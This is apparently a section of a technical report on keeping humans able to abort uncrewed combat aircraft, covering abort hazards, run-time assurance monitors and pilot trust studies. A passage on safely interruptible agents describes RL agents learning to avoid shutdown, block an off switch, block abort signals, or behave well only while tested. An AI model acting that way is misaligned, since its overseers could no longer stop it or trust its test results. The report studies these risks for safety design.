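Several of the defaults work only because someone is in the cockpit. If the selector develops a fault or receives nothing from the monitor, it gives control to the safety pilot. On an uncrewed aircraft, the same default would give control to no one, or to a remote pilot whose link may also have failed. The alert for lost communications also has a problem, because the wingman needs a working radio to send it.

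The analysis is least detailed on the handover itself. Hobbs and colleagues simplified their diagram by leaving out the cockpit interface that activates and deactivates the network, and they do not analyse the pilot's takeover switch as a separate command in their tables. Many of their requirements end with an instruction to follow a contingency plan. The researchers acknowledge that writing those plans is a "non-trivial task" and describe the requirements as early work.

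### What a single-action abort requires

Engineers often require two separate actions to start something dangerous but only one to stop it. With a single-action abort, one deliberate act, such as pressing a button, is enough to abort in any mode, without a menu, a second confirmation or a software check that could block the command. An operator with three seconds to act does not have time to search a display for the right page.

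The Pentagon's *Software System Safety Engineering Handbook* of 2010 calls for at least one designed safe state in each phase of operation, and for feedback that confirms when a critical function has happened. An abort command therefore needs a safe state to put the aircraft in and a way to confirm to the operator that the aircraft has reached it. It also needs a lot of testing, because software that handles errors is itself a common source of them. In one fault-tolerant switching system cited in the handbook, the part that detected and responded to errors caused about two-thirds of the failures traced to design faults.

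"Abort" can mean switching off the software controller, breaking off an attack, diverting or disarming a weapon in flight, or ending the whole flight. The analysis below applies STPA to these four levels. It is original to this report and uses published designs as examples where they exist.

### Switching off the software controller

The single action must transfer flight control authority from the software to something that can fly the aircraft. The XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet that machine-learning agents first flew in July 2023, provides a published example. Its remote pilot could disable the agent at any time, and the aircraft disabled it automatically outside set limits of speed and altitude. Transition software then levelled the wings and nose, steadied the speed and gave control to the remote pilot. Levelling off first is a good idea because the aircraft can keep flying that way for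 a while if the pilot is slow to respond.

If the command is late, the agent flies on for as long as the delay lasts, which matters most close to the ground or another aircraft. If the command never arrives, only the automatic protections remain. Bowers and Thomas applied STPA before the flights and found weaknesses in these protections. The aircraft limited the size of each command but did not block dangerous combinations of commands or a series of inputs that swung the aircraft back and forth more and more violently. The testers also could not check the automatic cut-off without flying the aircraft up to its real limits.

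A mistaken switch-off on a test range wastes a test point, but in combat it could lead to the loss of the aircraft, because flying straight and level is a poor response to an approaching missile. The safe state for this abort therefore depends on where the aircraft is, and a designer may need to define one for the range and another for combat.

The remote pilot must also be able to tell whether the switch-off worked. On the XQ-58A, the pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing, and "autonomy mode" did not always mean the agent was in control. Bowers and Thomas recommended an unambiguous indication. They also found that some problems needed workarounds because the design was already settled, and they advised using STPA during design instead.

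Switching off the flying software does not necessarily stop an attack. If a separate program runs the launch sequence, it could still release a missile just after the aircraft levels off. The switch must either stop that program too or make it obvious that it doesn't.

### Breaking off the attack

While the missile is still on the aircraft, one action must cancel the pilot's approval, stop the launch sequence and make the weapon safe, but leave the flight software running so that the aircraft can turn away. The wingman should end up still carrying its weapons but without permission to fire, and should need a new approval before it can start another attack.

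If an abort command arrives after the aircraft has fired, the system must tell the pilot immediately, because the pilot may still have a few seconds to divert the missile. If it arrives just before launch, the missile's battery may already have been activated. Many missile batteries can be activated only once, so the aircraft may return with a missile that can no longer be fired.

If an abort command is lost, the attack goes ahead under the earlier approval. One remedy is to require a continuous signal of consent from the pilot and stop the launch if that signal is lost, but jamming would then stop the launch too.

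Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. Suppose a pilot approves a shot over a satellite link, then sends an abort by direct radio, which is faster. The abort arrives first, when there is nothing to cancel, and the approval follows. If the wingman obeys the latest message received, it fires. To prevent this, the sender can number or time-stamp every order, and the wingman can treat an abort as cancelling all approvals sent before it.

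An abort command sent by mistake lets a target escape and perhaps shoot. With several wingmen, the command may also go to the wrong aircraft, which stops needlessly while the intended one continues.

The *STPA Handbook* notes that letting several operators send an abort command directly is faster than going through a chain of command, but each may assume that somebody else has acted. A reasonable rule is that anyone in the chain may stop an attack, as anyone may stop the Have Leash test, but only the pilot who holds weapon release authority may restart it.

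### Diverting or disarming a weapon in flight

In the published example of aborting a missile in flight, Predator and Reaper crews use the laser to steer it off its target. They can do this in a single action only if they have chosen a harmless spot before firing. Turning the laser off would be quicker, but the unguided missile would come down wherever its path took it. A missile that finds its own target and accepts no messages after launch cannot be aborted.

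Even a short delay greatly reduces how far a missile can be diverted. Suppose a missile can accelerate sideways at 5 g and has two seconds left to fly. If it responds at once, it can move its point of impact by about 100 metres. If the command takes 1.2 seconds to arrive, the missile has 0.8 seconds left and can move its point of impact by about 16 metres, which may not save anyone near the target.

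If the command to divert the missile is lost while the laser is still tracking the target, the missile hits the target. A designer could make the weapon disarm itself whenever its link fails, but then a jammer could protect the target. Diverting the missile by mistake wastes it, and may kill people if the chosen spot is no longer empty.

After a successful diversion, the missile has landed somewhere else, perhaps unexploded, and the aircraft may still carry others. The abort should therefore also cancel approval for the remaining missiles. It should not switch off whatever is aiming the laser, which is a good reason to keep the abort command separate from the one that disables the flight software.

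### Ending the flight

On test ranges, safety officers may need to bring down an uncrewed aircraft before it reaches people. A single command must end powered, controlled flight, for example by stopping the engine and setting the control surfaces so that the aircraft falls in a predictable area. None of the published designs described above includes such a command. When Hobbs and colleagues write about terminating the flight test, they mean that human pilots take control. This ambiguity is itself a hazard, because a controller who says "terminate" over the radio may mean either the exercise or the aircraft.

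A fast jet covers a kilometre every four seconds, so a late command to end the flight may bring it down outside the cleared area or across a border. If the command is lost, the aircraft flies on until its fallback takes over or its fuel runs out. Designers can make the aircraft end the flight automatically when the link fails. This may be sensible near a town, but in war it would let a jammer bring down every such aircraft in range.

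False aborts and failed ones both matter enough to appear in accident reports. A mistaken command to destroy the aircraft leaves a wreck, possibly with live weapons and in another country, so the case for a single action is weaker than for other aborts. An unguarded button is right for breaking off an attack, where a mistake usually means a missed opportunity, but a command that destroys the aircraft should have a guard over the switch and perhaps need a second person's agreement if there is time to get it.

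### Hazards that nobody thinks of

Leveson and Thomas describe their list of four ways a command can be unsafe as "provably complete". The proof covers only the categories, so analysts still have to think of the situations that belong in them, such as an abort overtaking an approval or a display showing the wrong controller.

The Pentagon's *Software System Safety Engineering Handbook* gives two examples of what designers can miss. On an experimental F-16, each flight-control channel registered the others as failed. The backup did not engage, because nobody had anticipated two channels failing at once. In a Navy system, engineers left in a file editor so that maintenance staff could update the software. Sailors found it and used it to fix problems, and one of their fixes overrode a safety interlock and could have launched a weapon by accident. STPA encourages analysts to consider misunderstandings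 and improvised fixes, but analysts may still miss the relevant ones.

Hobbs and colleagues simplified their analysis by assuming daylight, clear weather, two aircraft and preplanned manoeuvres. They also expected the pilots or ground crew to notice any conditions outside the plan. Most importantly, they assumed there was no adversary, although their list of possible causes includes a malicious actor taking control of the aircraft.

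The method doesn't require that assumption, as analysts can use the same steps for security. Adding an enemy would change some of the requirements. For example, the wingman is supposed to check that the position it receives from the lead is reasonable. This is a good way to catch a faulty sensor, but an enemy who wanted to draw the wingman across a border would send a series of false positions that all looked reasonable.

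## Mathematical guarantees: monitors, backup manoeuvres and interruption

The Have Leash wingman depended on a run-time assurance monitor to keep it clear of the lead aircraft and inside its boundary. Hazard analysis can show that an aircraft needs such a monitor, but not that the monitor works. Engineers can prove that the monitor will prevent any command from a pilot or an AI from taking the aircraft past its limits, provided the aircraft behaves as their model predicts. Most of the practical difficulty lies in meeting that condition.

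### Primary controller, monitor and backup

Run-time assurance has three parts. The primary controller flies the mission, and may be a neural network, a conventional autopilot or a human. The monitor checks the aircraft's state, and usually the primary controller's latest command, against a set of limits. The backup controller flies a simple manoeuvre that engineers understand well, such as a climb or a level turn. The monitor passes on the primary controller's commands unchanged as long as they are safe.

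F-16s have carried a system of this kind since 2014. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on the method, describes how it saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student blacked out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another jet ordered the student three times by radio to recover, but the student could not respond. The collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

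Designs differ in how they intervene. A switching design replaces the primary controller's command with the backup manoeuvre, then returns control as soon as the aircraft is safe again. A latched design also switches, but the backup keeps control until a set condition is met, such as the aircraft reaching a certain height. A filtering design changes the command only as much as needed to keep the aircraft within its limits. In the Have Leash analysis, Hobbs and colleagues chose a filter, backed by the test aircraft's safety trips as a second, switching layer.

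A switching design can alternate repeatedly between the AI and the backup. If the AI steers towards a boundary, the backup turns the aircraft away, the AI regains control and turns it back, and the cycle repeats. Latching the backup prevents this but delays the AI's return to control. The same choice arises with link loss. If an aircraft leaves its fallback whenever the signal briefly returns, a weak link could make it alternate between flying home and resuming its mission. A latched fallback, which ends only when the operator deliberately takes control, is probably safer.

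### Safe now, but not for long

An aircraft can be within all its limits and still be certain to break one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman that must stay at least 30 metres from its lead. At 31 metres it obeys the rule, but it will break it if it is closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time. They distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that obeys the limits now, from the safe set, which contains only states from which a controller can keep the aircraft within them.

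The simplest case is a car driving towards a wall. If it can brake at a rate *a* and the wall is a distance *d* away, the car is safe only if the square of its speed is at most 2*ad*. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour is in the constraint set but not in the safe set. To prove that a vehicle never leaves its safe set, engineers show that at every point on the set's edge, the vehicle can physically carry out a command that stops it from crossing.

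A control barrier function turns this into a rule that a computer can apply many times a second. Its value, *h*, is positive inside the safe set and zero on the edge, so it measures the remaining margin. The rule lets *h* fall no faster than a fixed multiple of *h*. This hardly restricts the aircraft far from the edge, but the allowed rate of fall shrinks with the margin and reaches zero at the edge. A filter picks the command closest to the primary controller's command from all those that satisfy the rule.

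Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, used such a filter to keep a simulated aircraft away from another aircraft and behind several boundaries at the same time. Their proof assumes no limit on how hard the aircraft can manoeuvre, so the guarantee may not hold for a real aircraft. For example, a filter might let the distance to a boundary shrink by at most a tenth of its current value each second. An aircraft flying straight at the boundary at 200 metres per second satisfies this rule until it is 2 km away. At that speed, its turning radius with 60 degrees of bank is 2.35 km, so a turn at that bank can no longer keep it from crossing.

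Part of the solution is to include heading and bank in *h*, because moving the stick does not immediately change the closing speed. This does not address the limits on the controls. Engineers can cap the commands, or relax the rule when the aircraft cannot satisfy it, but Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that either method loses the formal guarantee. They instead tuned their controllers so that the commands stayed reasonable in simulation.

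### The backup-set construction

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid this problem by starting from a manoeuvre that the aircraft can fly. Their system, Guardrails, ran on the X-62A in 2024. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began immediately. The current state is safe if the predicted path stays within every limit and ends in the backup set, a group of states in which the backup controller can hold the aircraft indefinitely. Because aeroplanes can't stop in mid-air, the backup set is often a circle in clear airspace.

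The margin *h* is either how close the predicted path comes to breaking a limit or how far inside the backup set it ends, whichever is smaller. This construction may leave out some states from which a better manoeuvre could keep the aircraft safe, but it can be much easier to compute than the full safe set.

The backup manoeuvre in Guardrails is a level turn through 180 degrees. With a single straight boundary, the aircraft can then fly away from it for as long as the model allows. Inside a closed box, it would eventually reach the opposite side, so the proof would need a manoeuvre that ends differently, for example in a circle.

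Guardrails does not switch abruptly to the backup. It blends the two sets of commands, using a number λ between 0 and 1:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's or AI's command + λ × backup command

On the edge of the safe set, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. Far inside the set, λ is close to 0. Singletary and colleagues use λ = e^(−β*h*), where β sets how sharply the backup takes over. If the margin *h* is in seconds and β is 0.2 per second, the backup has about 5 percent of the control at 15 seconds, 37 percent at 5 seconds and 82 percent at 1 second.

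The pilot and the backup therefore share flight control authority, with no single moment of handover. This avoids a sudden jolt and leaves the pilot some control near a limit, but the pilot may not know how much. Averaging two sensible commands can also produce a bad one. If the pilot commands a left bank, the backup commands a right bank and λ is one half, the aircraft may fly straight on towards the boundary. The guarantee still holds because λ keeps rising until the backup's command dominates.

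The two theorems behind Guardrails show that the safe set exists and that the blended controller never leaves it. They depend on several assumptions:

- The aircraft starts inside the safe set.
- The backup controller really can hold the aircraft in the backup set.
- The model's equations describe the aircraft correctly, including its response to commands.
- The limits, the model and both controllers respond to small changes in the aircraft's state with proportionately small changes of their own. The pilot's or AI's commands may still jump from one moment to the next.

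The last assumption is easy to break by accident. Guardrails turns left or right, whichever way is shorter. When the aircraft meets a boundary exactly head-on, both ways are equally short, and a tiny change in heading can reverse the choice. A designer would have to make the aircraft commit to one side.

The theorems also treat time as continuous, whereas a real computer checks a finite number of points along the predicted path. Hobbs and colleagues note that these checks do not strictly prove the path is safe between those points, but are good enough for most practical purposes. Predicting further ahead usually enlarges the safe set but also makes the prediction more sensitive to noise.

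### A boundary met head-on

Suppose a wingman flies at 200 metres per second straight towards a border. In a level turn, the load on the wings in g is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle. The turning radius is the square of the speed divided by the product of gravitational acceleration and the tangent of the bank angle. At 60 degrees of bank, the load is 2 g, the radius is about 2.35 km, and the aircraft takes about 37 seconds to reverse course.

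The aircraft comes closest to the border halfway through the turn, when it is flying parallel to the border and has moved forward by one turning radius. It must therefore start the turn at least 2.35 km from the border. The table shows how much this distance varies with speed and bank angle.

| Speed | Bank | Load | Minimum distance from the border | Time to reverse course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
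| 200 m/s | 45° | 1.4 g | 4.1 km | 64 s |
| 200 m/s | 60° | 2.0 g | 2.35 km | 37 s |
| 200 m/s | 75° | 3.9 g | 1.1 km | 17 s |
| 250 m/s | 60° | 2.0 g | 3.7 km | 46 s |
| 300 m/s | 60° | 2.0 g | 5.3 km | 55 s |

An aircraft needs much less distance if it meets the border at a shallow angle. At 30 degrees, the aircraft in the second row needs only about 315 metres.

The aircraft travels 200 metres during each second of delay. If a remote pilot has to order the turn over a satellite link that takes 1.2 seconds each way, the aircraft covers 480 metres because of the link and another 600 during the three seconds the pilot takes to notice and decide. A monitor on the aircraft avoids both delays, which is a good reason to put it there. The aircraft still needs time to roll into the turn, which may add as much as 400 metres if rolling takes two seconds.

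The Guardrails model also leaves out wind. A wind of 30 metres per second towards the border would carry the aircraft some 550 metres further before it was flying parallel to the border. Navigation errors add to this distance. Search (2025) notes in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that without GPS, an aircraft's inertial navigation, which works out position from its own motion, often drifts by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. At that rate, the error reaches about 740 metres after half an hour. With all these allowances, the monitor would have to act about 4 km from the border. Leaving them out makes the monitor less intrusive, but it may then let the aircraft cross the border while calculating that the aircraft has not.

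### Silence and fuel

An onboard monitor can turn the wingman away from a fixed border without a radio link. But a commander may want the wingman to go near the border only while its pilot can call it back. The wingman then needs enough room to wait out its link-loss timer and still turn. At 200 metres per second, with the same 60-degree turn, it needs 4.35 km with a ten-second timer and 8.35 km with a thirty-second timer.

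A designer can also calculate the longest silence the aircraft can tolerate at a given distance from the border, by subtracting the turning radius from that distance and dividing by the speed. The result is 38 seconds at 10 km, 13 seconds at 5 km and zero at 2.35 km. A timer that shortens as the aircraft nears the border makes more sense than a fixed one, because the aircraft can then ignore brief dropouts caused by its own steep turns in the middle of its patrol area.

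Some limits depend on the datalink. If the wingman gets the lead's position by radio, that information starts to go out of date as soon as the messages stop. A lead aircraft that pulls into a level 4 g turn can be about 75 metres from its predicted position after two seconds. A wingman that was 100 metres away can then no longer guarantee 30 metres of separation unless it has moved away or can measure the distance with its own sensor. A useful timer for close formation is therefore very short.

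The same method applies to fuel. Suppose the wingman loses its link 400 km from base while flying directly away at 200 metres per second, with a 30-second timer. It flies outwards for 30 seconds, takes 37 seconds to turn around and needs another 30 seconds to get back to where it lost the link. The journey home from there takes 33 minutes, so it needs about 35 minutes of fuel. Circling for ten minutes in case the link returns raises this to 45 minutes, and a headwind of 30 metres per second raises it to 51. An aircraft with less fuel than that, plus a reserve for landing, is already outside its safe set even if it is still flying normally.

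Fuel also limits how long an aircraft can wait by circling. Hobbs and colleagues include fuel as a constraint in a spacecraft example, where the craft can drift in a safe orbit without burning any. An aeroplane can circle indefinitely only in a model that ignores fuel, so a complete proof has to end with the aircraft on the ground. A Reaper that flies to a preprogrammed area and waits for its crew must still land before its fuel runs out. To complete the proof for a similar aircraft, engineers would need an open runway and either an automatic landing system or another crew that can land the aircraft there.

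### Limits that equations cannot express

The proofs can cover position, height, load and separation because aircraft can measure these and engineers can predict how they change. No equation determines whether a target is lawful or whether a commander still wants to destroy it, so the proofs cannot cover those questions.

A monitor could still enforce some rules about firing, such as an expiry time for the pilot's approval, and engineers could prove that the launch software obeys them. But the proof would not show that the pilot identified the object on the radar correctly or was right to approve the shot.

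Even for flight, a guarantee is only as reliable as its model of the aircraft. Guardrails treats the aircraft as a single point and assumes that its nose always points in the direction of travel. Singletary and colleagues argue that simple models can work well in practice, and the flights largely support this, although the measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The model may be less accurate in combat, where a damaged wing or a missile that fails to leave its rail can make the aircraft turn more slowly than predicted. False GPS signals would make the monitor enforce a border in the wrong place.

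The limits may also be wrong for the situation. A monitor that forces a predictable 37-second turn to keep the aircraft out of forbidden airspace may get it shot down if a missile is approaching. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues lists changing risk tolerance and the ability to turn the monitor off among the things designers should consider. A pilot in the cockpit can turn it off with a switch. On an uncrewed jet, somebody has to send the order by radio or decide before take-off when the software may ignore the monitor. An enemy who can fake the radio order can also turn the monitor off.

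### Why the monitor sits outside the learned controller

An AI trained to respect the limits without a separate monitor would be hard to check. The Have Leash analysis cites an estimate that traditional methods could need hundreds of billions of hours of testing to show that an autonomous controller is safe. A separate monitor is easier to check because it only has to keep the aircraft within limits, not win a fight. Its proof also remains valid when engineers retrain the AI, as long as the aircraft and the limits stay the same.

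Training alone does not reliably teach a flight controller to respect limits. Many flight controllers are trained with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and adjusts itself to increase a numerical reward. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, trained a small interceptor drone this way. They ended a training run if the drone stalled, flew too low or left the permitted area. Stalling was still one of their main difficulties, and they added a penalty that grew as the wing approached a stall.

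Engineers can also run the monitor during training, but the AI may come to depend on it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. In one two-dimensional docking experiment, agents trained with a monitor succeeded 92 percent of the time with it on and 34 percent with it off. Penalising agents for triggering the monitor made dependence less likely but did not always prevent it. Penalised agents' success in two dimensions still fell from 73 to 46 percent when the monitor was off, though in three dimensions they did about equally well with or without it.

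The agents that performed best most consistently had trained without a monitor, with a penalty for breaking the limits. This suggests training an air-combat AI that way in simulation and adding the monitor for flight. But spacecraft docking is very different from air combat, and a penalty does not replace the monitor. In experiments with simple control problems, *Learning When to Act* (2026) found that a reward for stability could not replace the monitor. An air force that does train with a monitor should find out how the AI flies without one before allowing anyone to turn the monitor off.

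Separate software does not make the monitor fully independent of the AI. If both get the aircraft's position from the same faulty sensor, both can make the same error. A separate source of data would help, but it would add weight and cost money.

### What interruptions teach a learning agent

Stopping an agent while it is learning may change what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and a human then shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This reduces the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted it to fetch boxes. A more capable agent might learn to disable its off switch.

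Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it still ends up with the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. This can depend on how the learner estimates the value of an action. Q-learning, a standard method, adds the immediate reward to the value of the best action available next, even if a human then forces a different one. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually comes next, even if it was forced, so interruptions affect its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, unless it is changed to use the action it would have chosen itself.

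The proof for Q-learning assumes that the number of situations is finite and that the agent keeps trying every action in each of them. Constant interruptions could prevent this, so Orseau and Armstrong let a button press fail occasionally, with the chance of failure shrinking towards zero. Under one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, about 7 percent of presses could still have no effect after a million steps, though a designer can choose a much smaller figure. Occasional failures are acceptable in a simulator but not for an abort command on an armed aircraft.

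They left open whether methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly could easily be made safely interruptible. These methods matter for air combat because the Have Leash analysis assumes one of them, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and Search used it to train an agent to fly a simulated F-16 down a tunnel. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) grouped related methods with Sarsa as not safely interruptible without changes. According to the paper, whether a method is safely interruptible depends on whether it learns from its own current behaviour, as Sarsa does, or can learn about one behaviour while following another, as Q-learning does.

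Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this explanation was wrong. A version of Sarsa that learns from its own behaviour can ignore interruptions just as Q-learning does. A method's response to interruptions depends on the quantity it tries to maximise. If it maximises the reward it actually collects, interruptions included, it has an incentive to avoid them. PPO learns from rewards collected this way, so it probably has the same incentive, but neither paper proves that.

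In one of their small simulated worlds, a supervisor tested each agent in simulation before the real task and stopped it if it exploited a flaw in the reward. Q-learning exploited the flaw during the test and was stopped every time. A method that maximised total reward behaved well in the test, then exploited the flaw in the real task. It earned more than Q-learning, but its fault was much harder to find.

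Ignoring interruptions has a drawback too. In another of these worlds, an agent could drink whisky that made its later movements unreliable. The agents trained with methods that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored anything that changed their chosen actions. An aircraft controller trained this way might ignore the effects of damage to its own controls.

This matters for air-combat agents because their training episodes often end when they break a limit. In Search's tunnel, touching a wall resets the simulation. *Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection* (2024), which also uses a simulated F-16, ends an episode when any of angle of attack, load or pitch rate exceeds its limit by 50%, or when two of them stay over their limits for two seconds. Ending an episode early removes any reward the agent could still have earned, so, as *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out,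 an agent can gain by prolonging the episode, even by blocking the human's switch.

The effect reverses if the remaining rewards are negative. Hamilton and colleagues added a constant to their pendulum reward to keep it mostly positive, because otherwise an agent might learn to end the episode as fast as possible. Suppose an air-combat agent loses one point for every second an opponent is behind it, and ten points for setting off a safety trip that ends the episode. If an opponent would stay behind it for the last minute, the agent loses ten points by setting off the trip and sixty by fighting on. In a real aircraft, the same behaviour would hand control to a safety pilot, or leave nobody in control, when the aircraft was already losing the fight.

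This is theory supported by toy simulations, not observed aircraft behaviour. A controller that only moves the stick and throttle has few ways to interfere with an abort command. If engineers stop its learning before flight, it learns nothing from interruptions in the air, so the risk comes from what it learned in the simulator. If training included abort commands sent by radio, and the simulator modelled the antenna, the controller might collect more reward by flying with a wing blocking the signal.

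Engineers should probably treat safety trips and human aborts differently in training. The agent should learn to avoid a stall or a boundary, so a trip should count as part of the task and carry a penalty large enough that the agent never gains by triggering it. Training should leave out a human abort's effect on future reward so that the agent does not learn to avoid aborts. Langlois and Everitt found that one method can handle both cases correctly if the designer can choose which interventions count as part of the world and which count as changes to the agent's actions.

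## Simulator trials and war games

Researchers put pilots in simulators to see whether they give commands in time and to the right aircraft, which a proof of how a monitor handles those commands can't establish. War games similarly test how commanders choose to respond when an uncrewed aircraft opens fire or an enemy shoots one down.

### AlphaDogfight, August 2020

The best-known simulator result in this field comes from the final of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials on 20 August 2020, where an AI agent called Falco beat a human pilot 5-0 in simulated F-16 gun fights. The pilot, identified only by the call sign Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. Heron Systems, a small company, had trained Falco for about five weeks on billions of dogfights against a league of 102 other agents.

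Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* describes what the simulation left out. Falco had perfect information about both aircraft. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and felt no g-forces in hard turns. Neither side fired a gun. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet long. The contest therefore did not include the decision to fire, which the Air Force promises to keep for a human, and Heron did not have to teach it to Falco.

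Falco had also not learned the training safety rules that forbid pilots from passing within 500 feet of another aircraft and limit the angles from which they may fire the gun. Against its AI opponents in the earlier rounds, Falco flew straight at the other aircraft while firing and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. Defense News reports that the agents also had no training in the rules that keep pilots from damaging the jet.

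It is hard to say how much this mattered. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme, said that both aircraft routinely broke the limits, so Banger was not keeping to them either. Banger's explanation was that years of obeying the rules had left him uncomfortable with flying so close or taking near head-on shots, and that the AI exploited this. That is plausible, but Falco also aimed more precisely, and five fights against one pilot are too few to separate the two causes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that Banger survived longer in each round, though he never hit Falco.

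Falco's 5-0 win is a reason to let software fly the aircraft in a close fight. No human supervised Falco or had to take over from it, so the result is not evidence about how a human would regain control.

### Whether pilots watch the AI or their own task

DARPA next studied whether pilots would leave the flying to an AI while they managed the battle. Test pilots flew in L-29s, two-seat jet trainers that the University of Iowa had fitted with sensors to record pilots' physical responses. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) also describes a simulator event in January 2023 that assessed how far pilots and AI agents were aligned.

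*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the live-flight experiments, in which nine pilots took part in nine short dogfight scenarios. Each pilot worked on a mission management task while monitoring the autonomous agent that controlled their aircraft. The researchers looked for signs of trust in how often pilots disengaged the agent, how they divided their glances between the agent's flying and their own task, and how heavy their mental workload was.

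These measures are better than asking pilots how they feel, but they are ambiguous. A pilot who hardly glances at the AI may trust it, or may be too busy to look. Disengaging it may show distrust or good judgement. Highland and colleagues left for future work whether the trust they measured was appropriate, too high or too low. To find out, an experimenter would have to know when the AI was about to make a mistake, most simply by planting the mistakes in the trial.

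Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system designed to improve how pilots divide their attention. Pilots carried out combat tasks during live manoeuvres, with and without the system. With it on, they performed better, had a lower workload and trusted the AI more, which is an improvement only if the AI is reliable enough to justify it. The AI's control of the aircraft was simulated, however, so the extra trust was not a response to a real AI's flying.

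The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) compared 17 military aviators' stated trust in automation with their use of it in a set of simulated cockpit tasks, and found that stated trust was not enough to predict how much automation they used. This is a reason to be careful with Colonel Helfrich's account of CCA pilots who decided they no longer needed to see certain information. The pilots may have been right, but confirming that would require a record of what they looked at and what they missed.

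One unreliable drone can make a pilot distrust the whole group, which researchers call the pull-down effect. Experienced fighter pilots could tell the reliable drones from the unreliable ones, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics of trust within human machine teams*. That is encouraging for CCAs, where one wingman with a damaged radar might otherwise lead the pilot to micromanage all of them.

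### Asking before taking control

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed recent experiment on handovers. Twenty-four Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: putting out warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a drifting circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. A computer model estimated their workload from the combination of tasks under way. When the estimate rose too high, the software either offered to take over a task or took it over without asking.

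Every aviator tried four versions of the system, which paired two kinds of handover with two kinds of display. In the voluntary versions, the software suggested a handover and the aviator decided whether to accept it, while in the forced versions the software made the handover itself. The "transparent" display showed what the automation was doing and why, and the other display gave much less information.

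Aviators understood the situation much better when they were asked first and handovers were voluntary. The effect size (eta squared) was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, and researchers usually count anything above 0.14 as large. Aviators also relied on the automation more sensibly and spent less time checking it while it worked.

Contrary to the researchers' prediction, transparent displays, which gave explanations, raised workload and did not significantly raise trust, and aviators understood the situation better without them. The worst combination was a forced handover with a full explanation, which gives pilots more to read when they are already busy. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing less by default and offering the explanation on request.

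Applying this directly to weapons would be a mistake, because the aviators were deciding whether to let software balance fuel tanks, where a poor decision loses a few points. A pilot who approves a missile launch needs to know why the software classified the target as hostile, even if reading the reasons takes effort. A sensible compromise might be to keep the display sparse on patrol and show the evidence for a target when the software proposes an attack.

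Voluntary handovers also require an operator who is able to consent. Vogl and colleagues acknowledge an argument that forced handovers can be vital when an operator is incapacitated or slow to respond. For example, the student F-16 pilot who blacked out over Arizona in 2016 could not have consented to a handover while unconscious.

Link loss is always a forced handover, because the aircraft can't contact the pilot first. If the aircraft hands control back as soon as the link recovers, the pilot gets it without warning and perhaps while looking at something else. A latched fallback makes the handover back voluntary by waiting for the pilot to take over, so Vogl and colleagues' results are another argument for it.

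### How many aircraft one pilot can supervise

Before taking over an aircraft, a pilot has to know where it is. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025) reports how long five professional military helicopter pilots took to find a drone on a map. In an attack helicopter simulator, the pilots used touchscreens to give drones tasks such as reconnaissance and attack, starting with one drone and working up to seven. Occasional text messages told them to look at a particular drone on the map. The researchers replayed the eye-tracking recordings at a tenth of normal speed to measure how long each pilot's gaze took to reach it.

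| Drones under control | Observations | Median time | Mean time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 s | 0.74 s | 0.66 s |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 s | 0.83 s | 0.23 s |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 s | 0.68 s | 0.40 s |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 s | 1.00 s | 0.75 s |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 s | 0.96 s | 0.71 s |

Shillig and colleagues had expected pilots to be able to keep track of at most five to seven drones, but now think awareness declines above two. The evidence for this is weak. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the mean time with four drones was shorter than with two. The researchers blame a few slow responses with two drones on inadequate training, and say that the change from two to three would be significant without them. That may be true, but excluding observations after seeing the results can produce a false effect. The number of drones also rose during the session, so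 the pilots had more practice by the time they had seven, which could have hidden a real decline.

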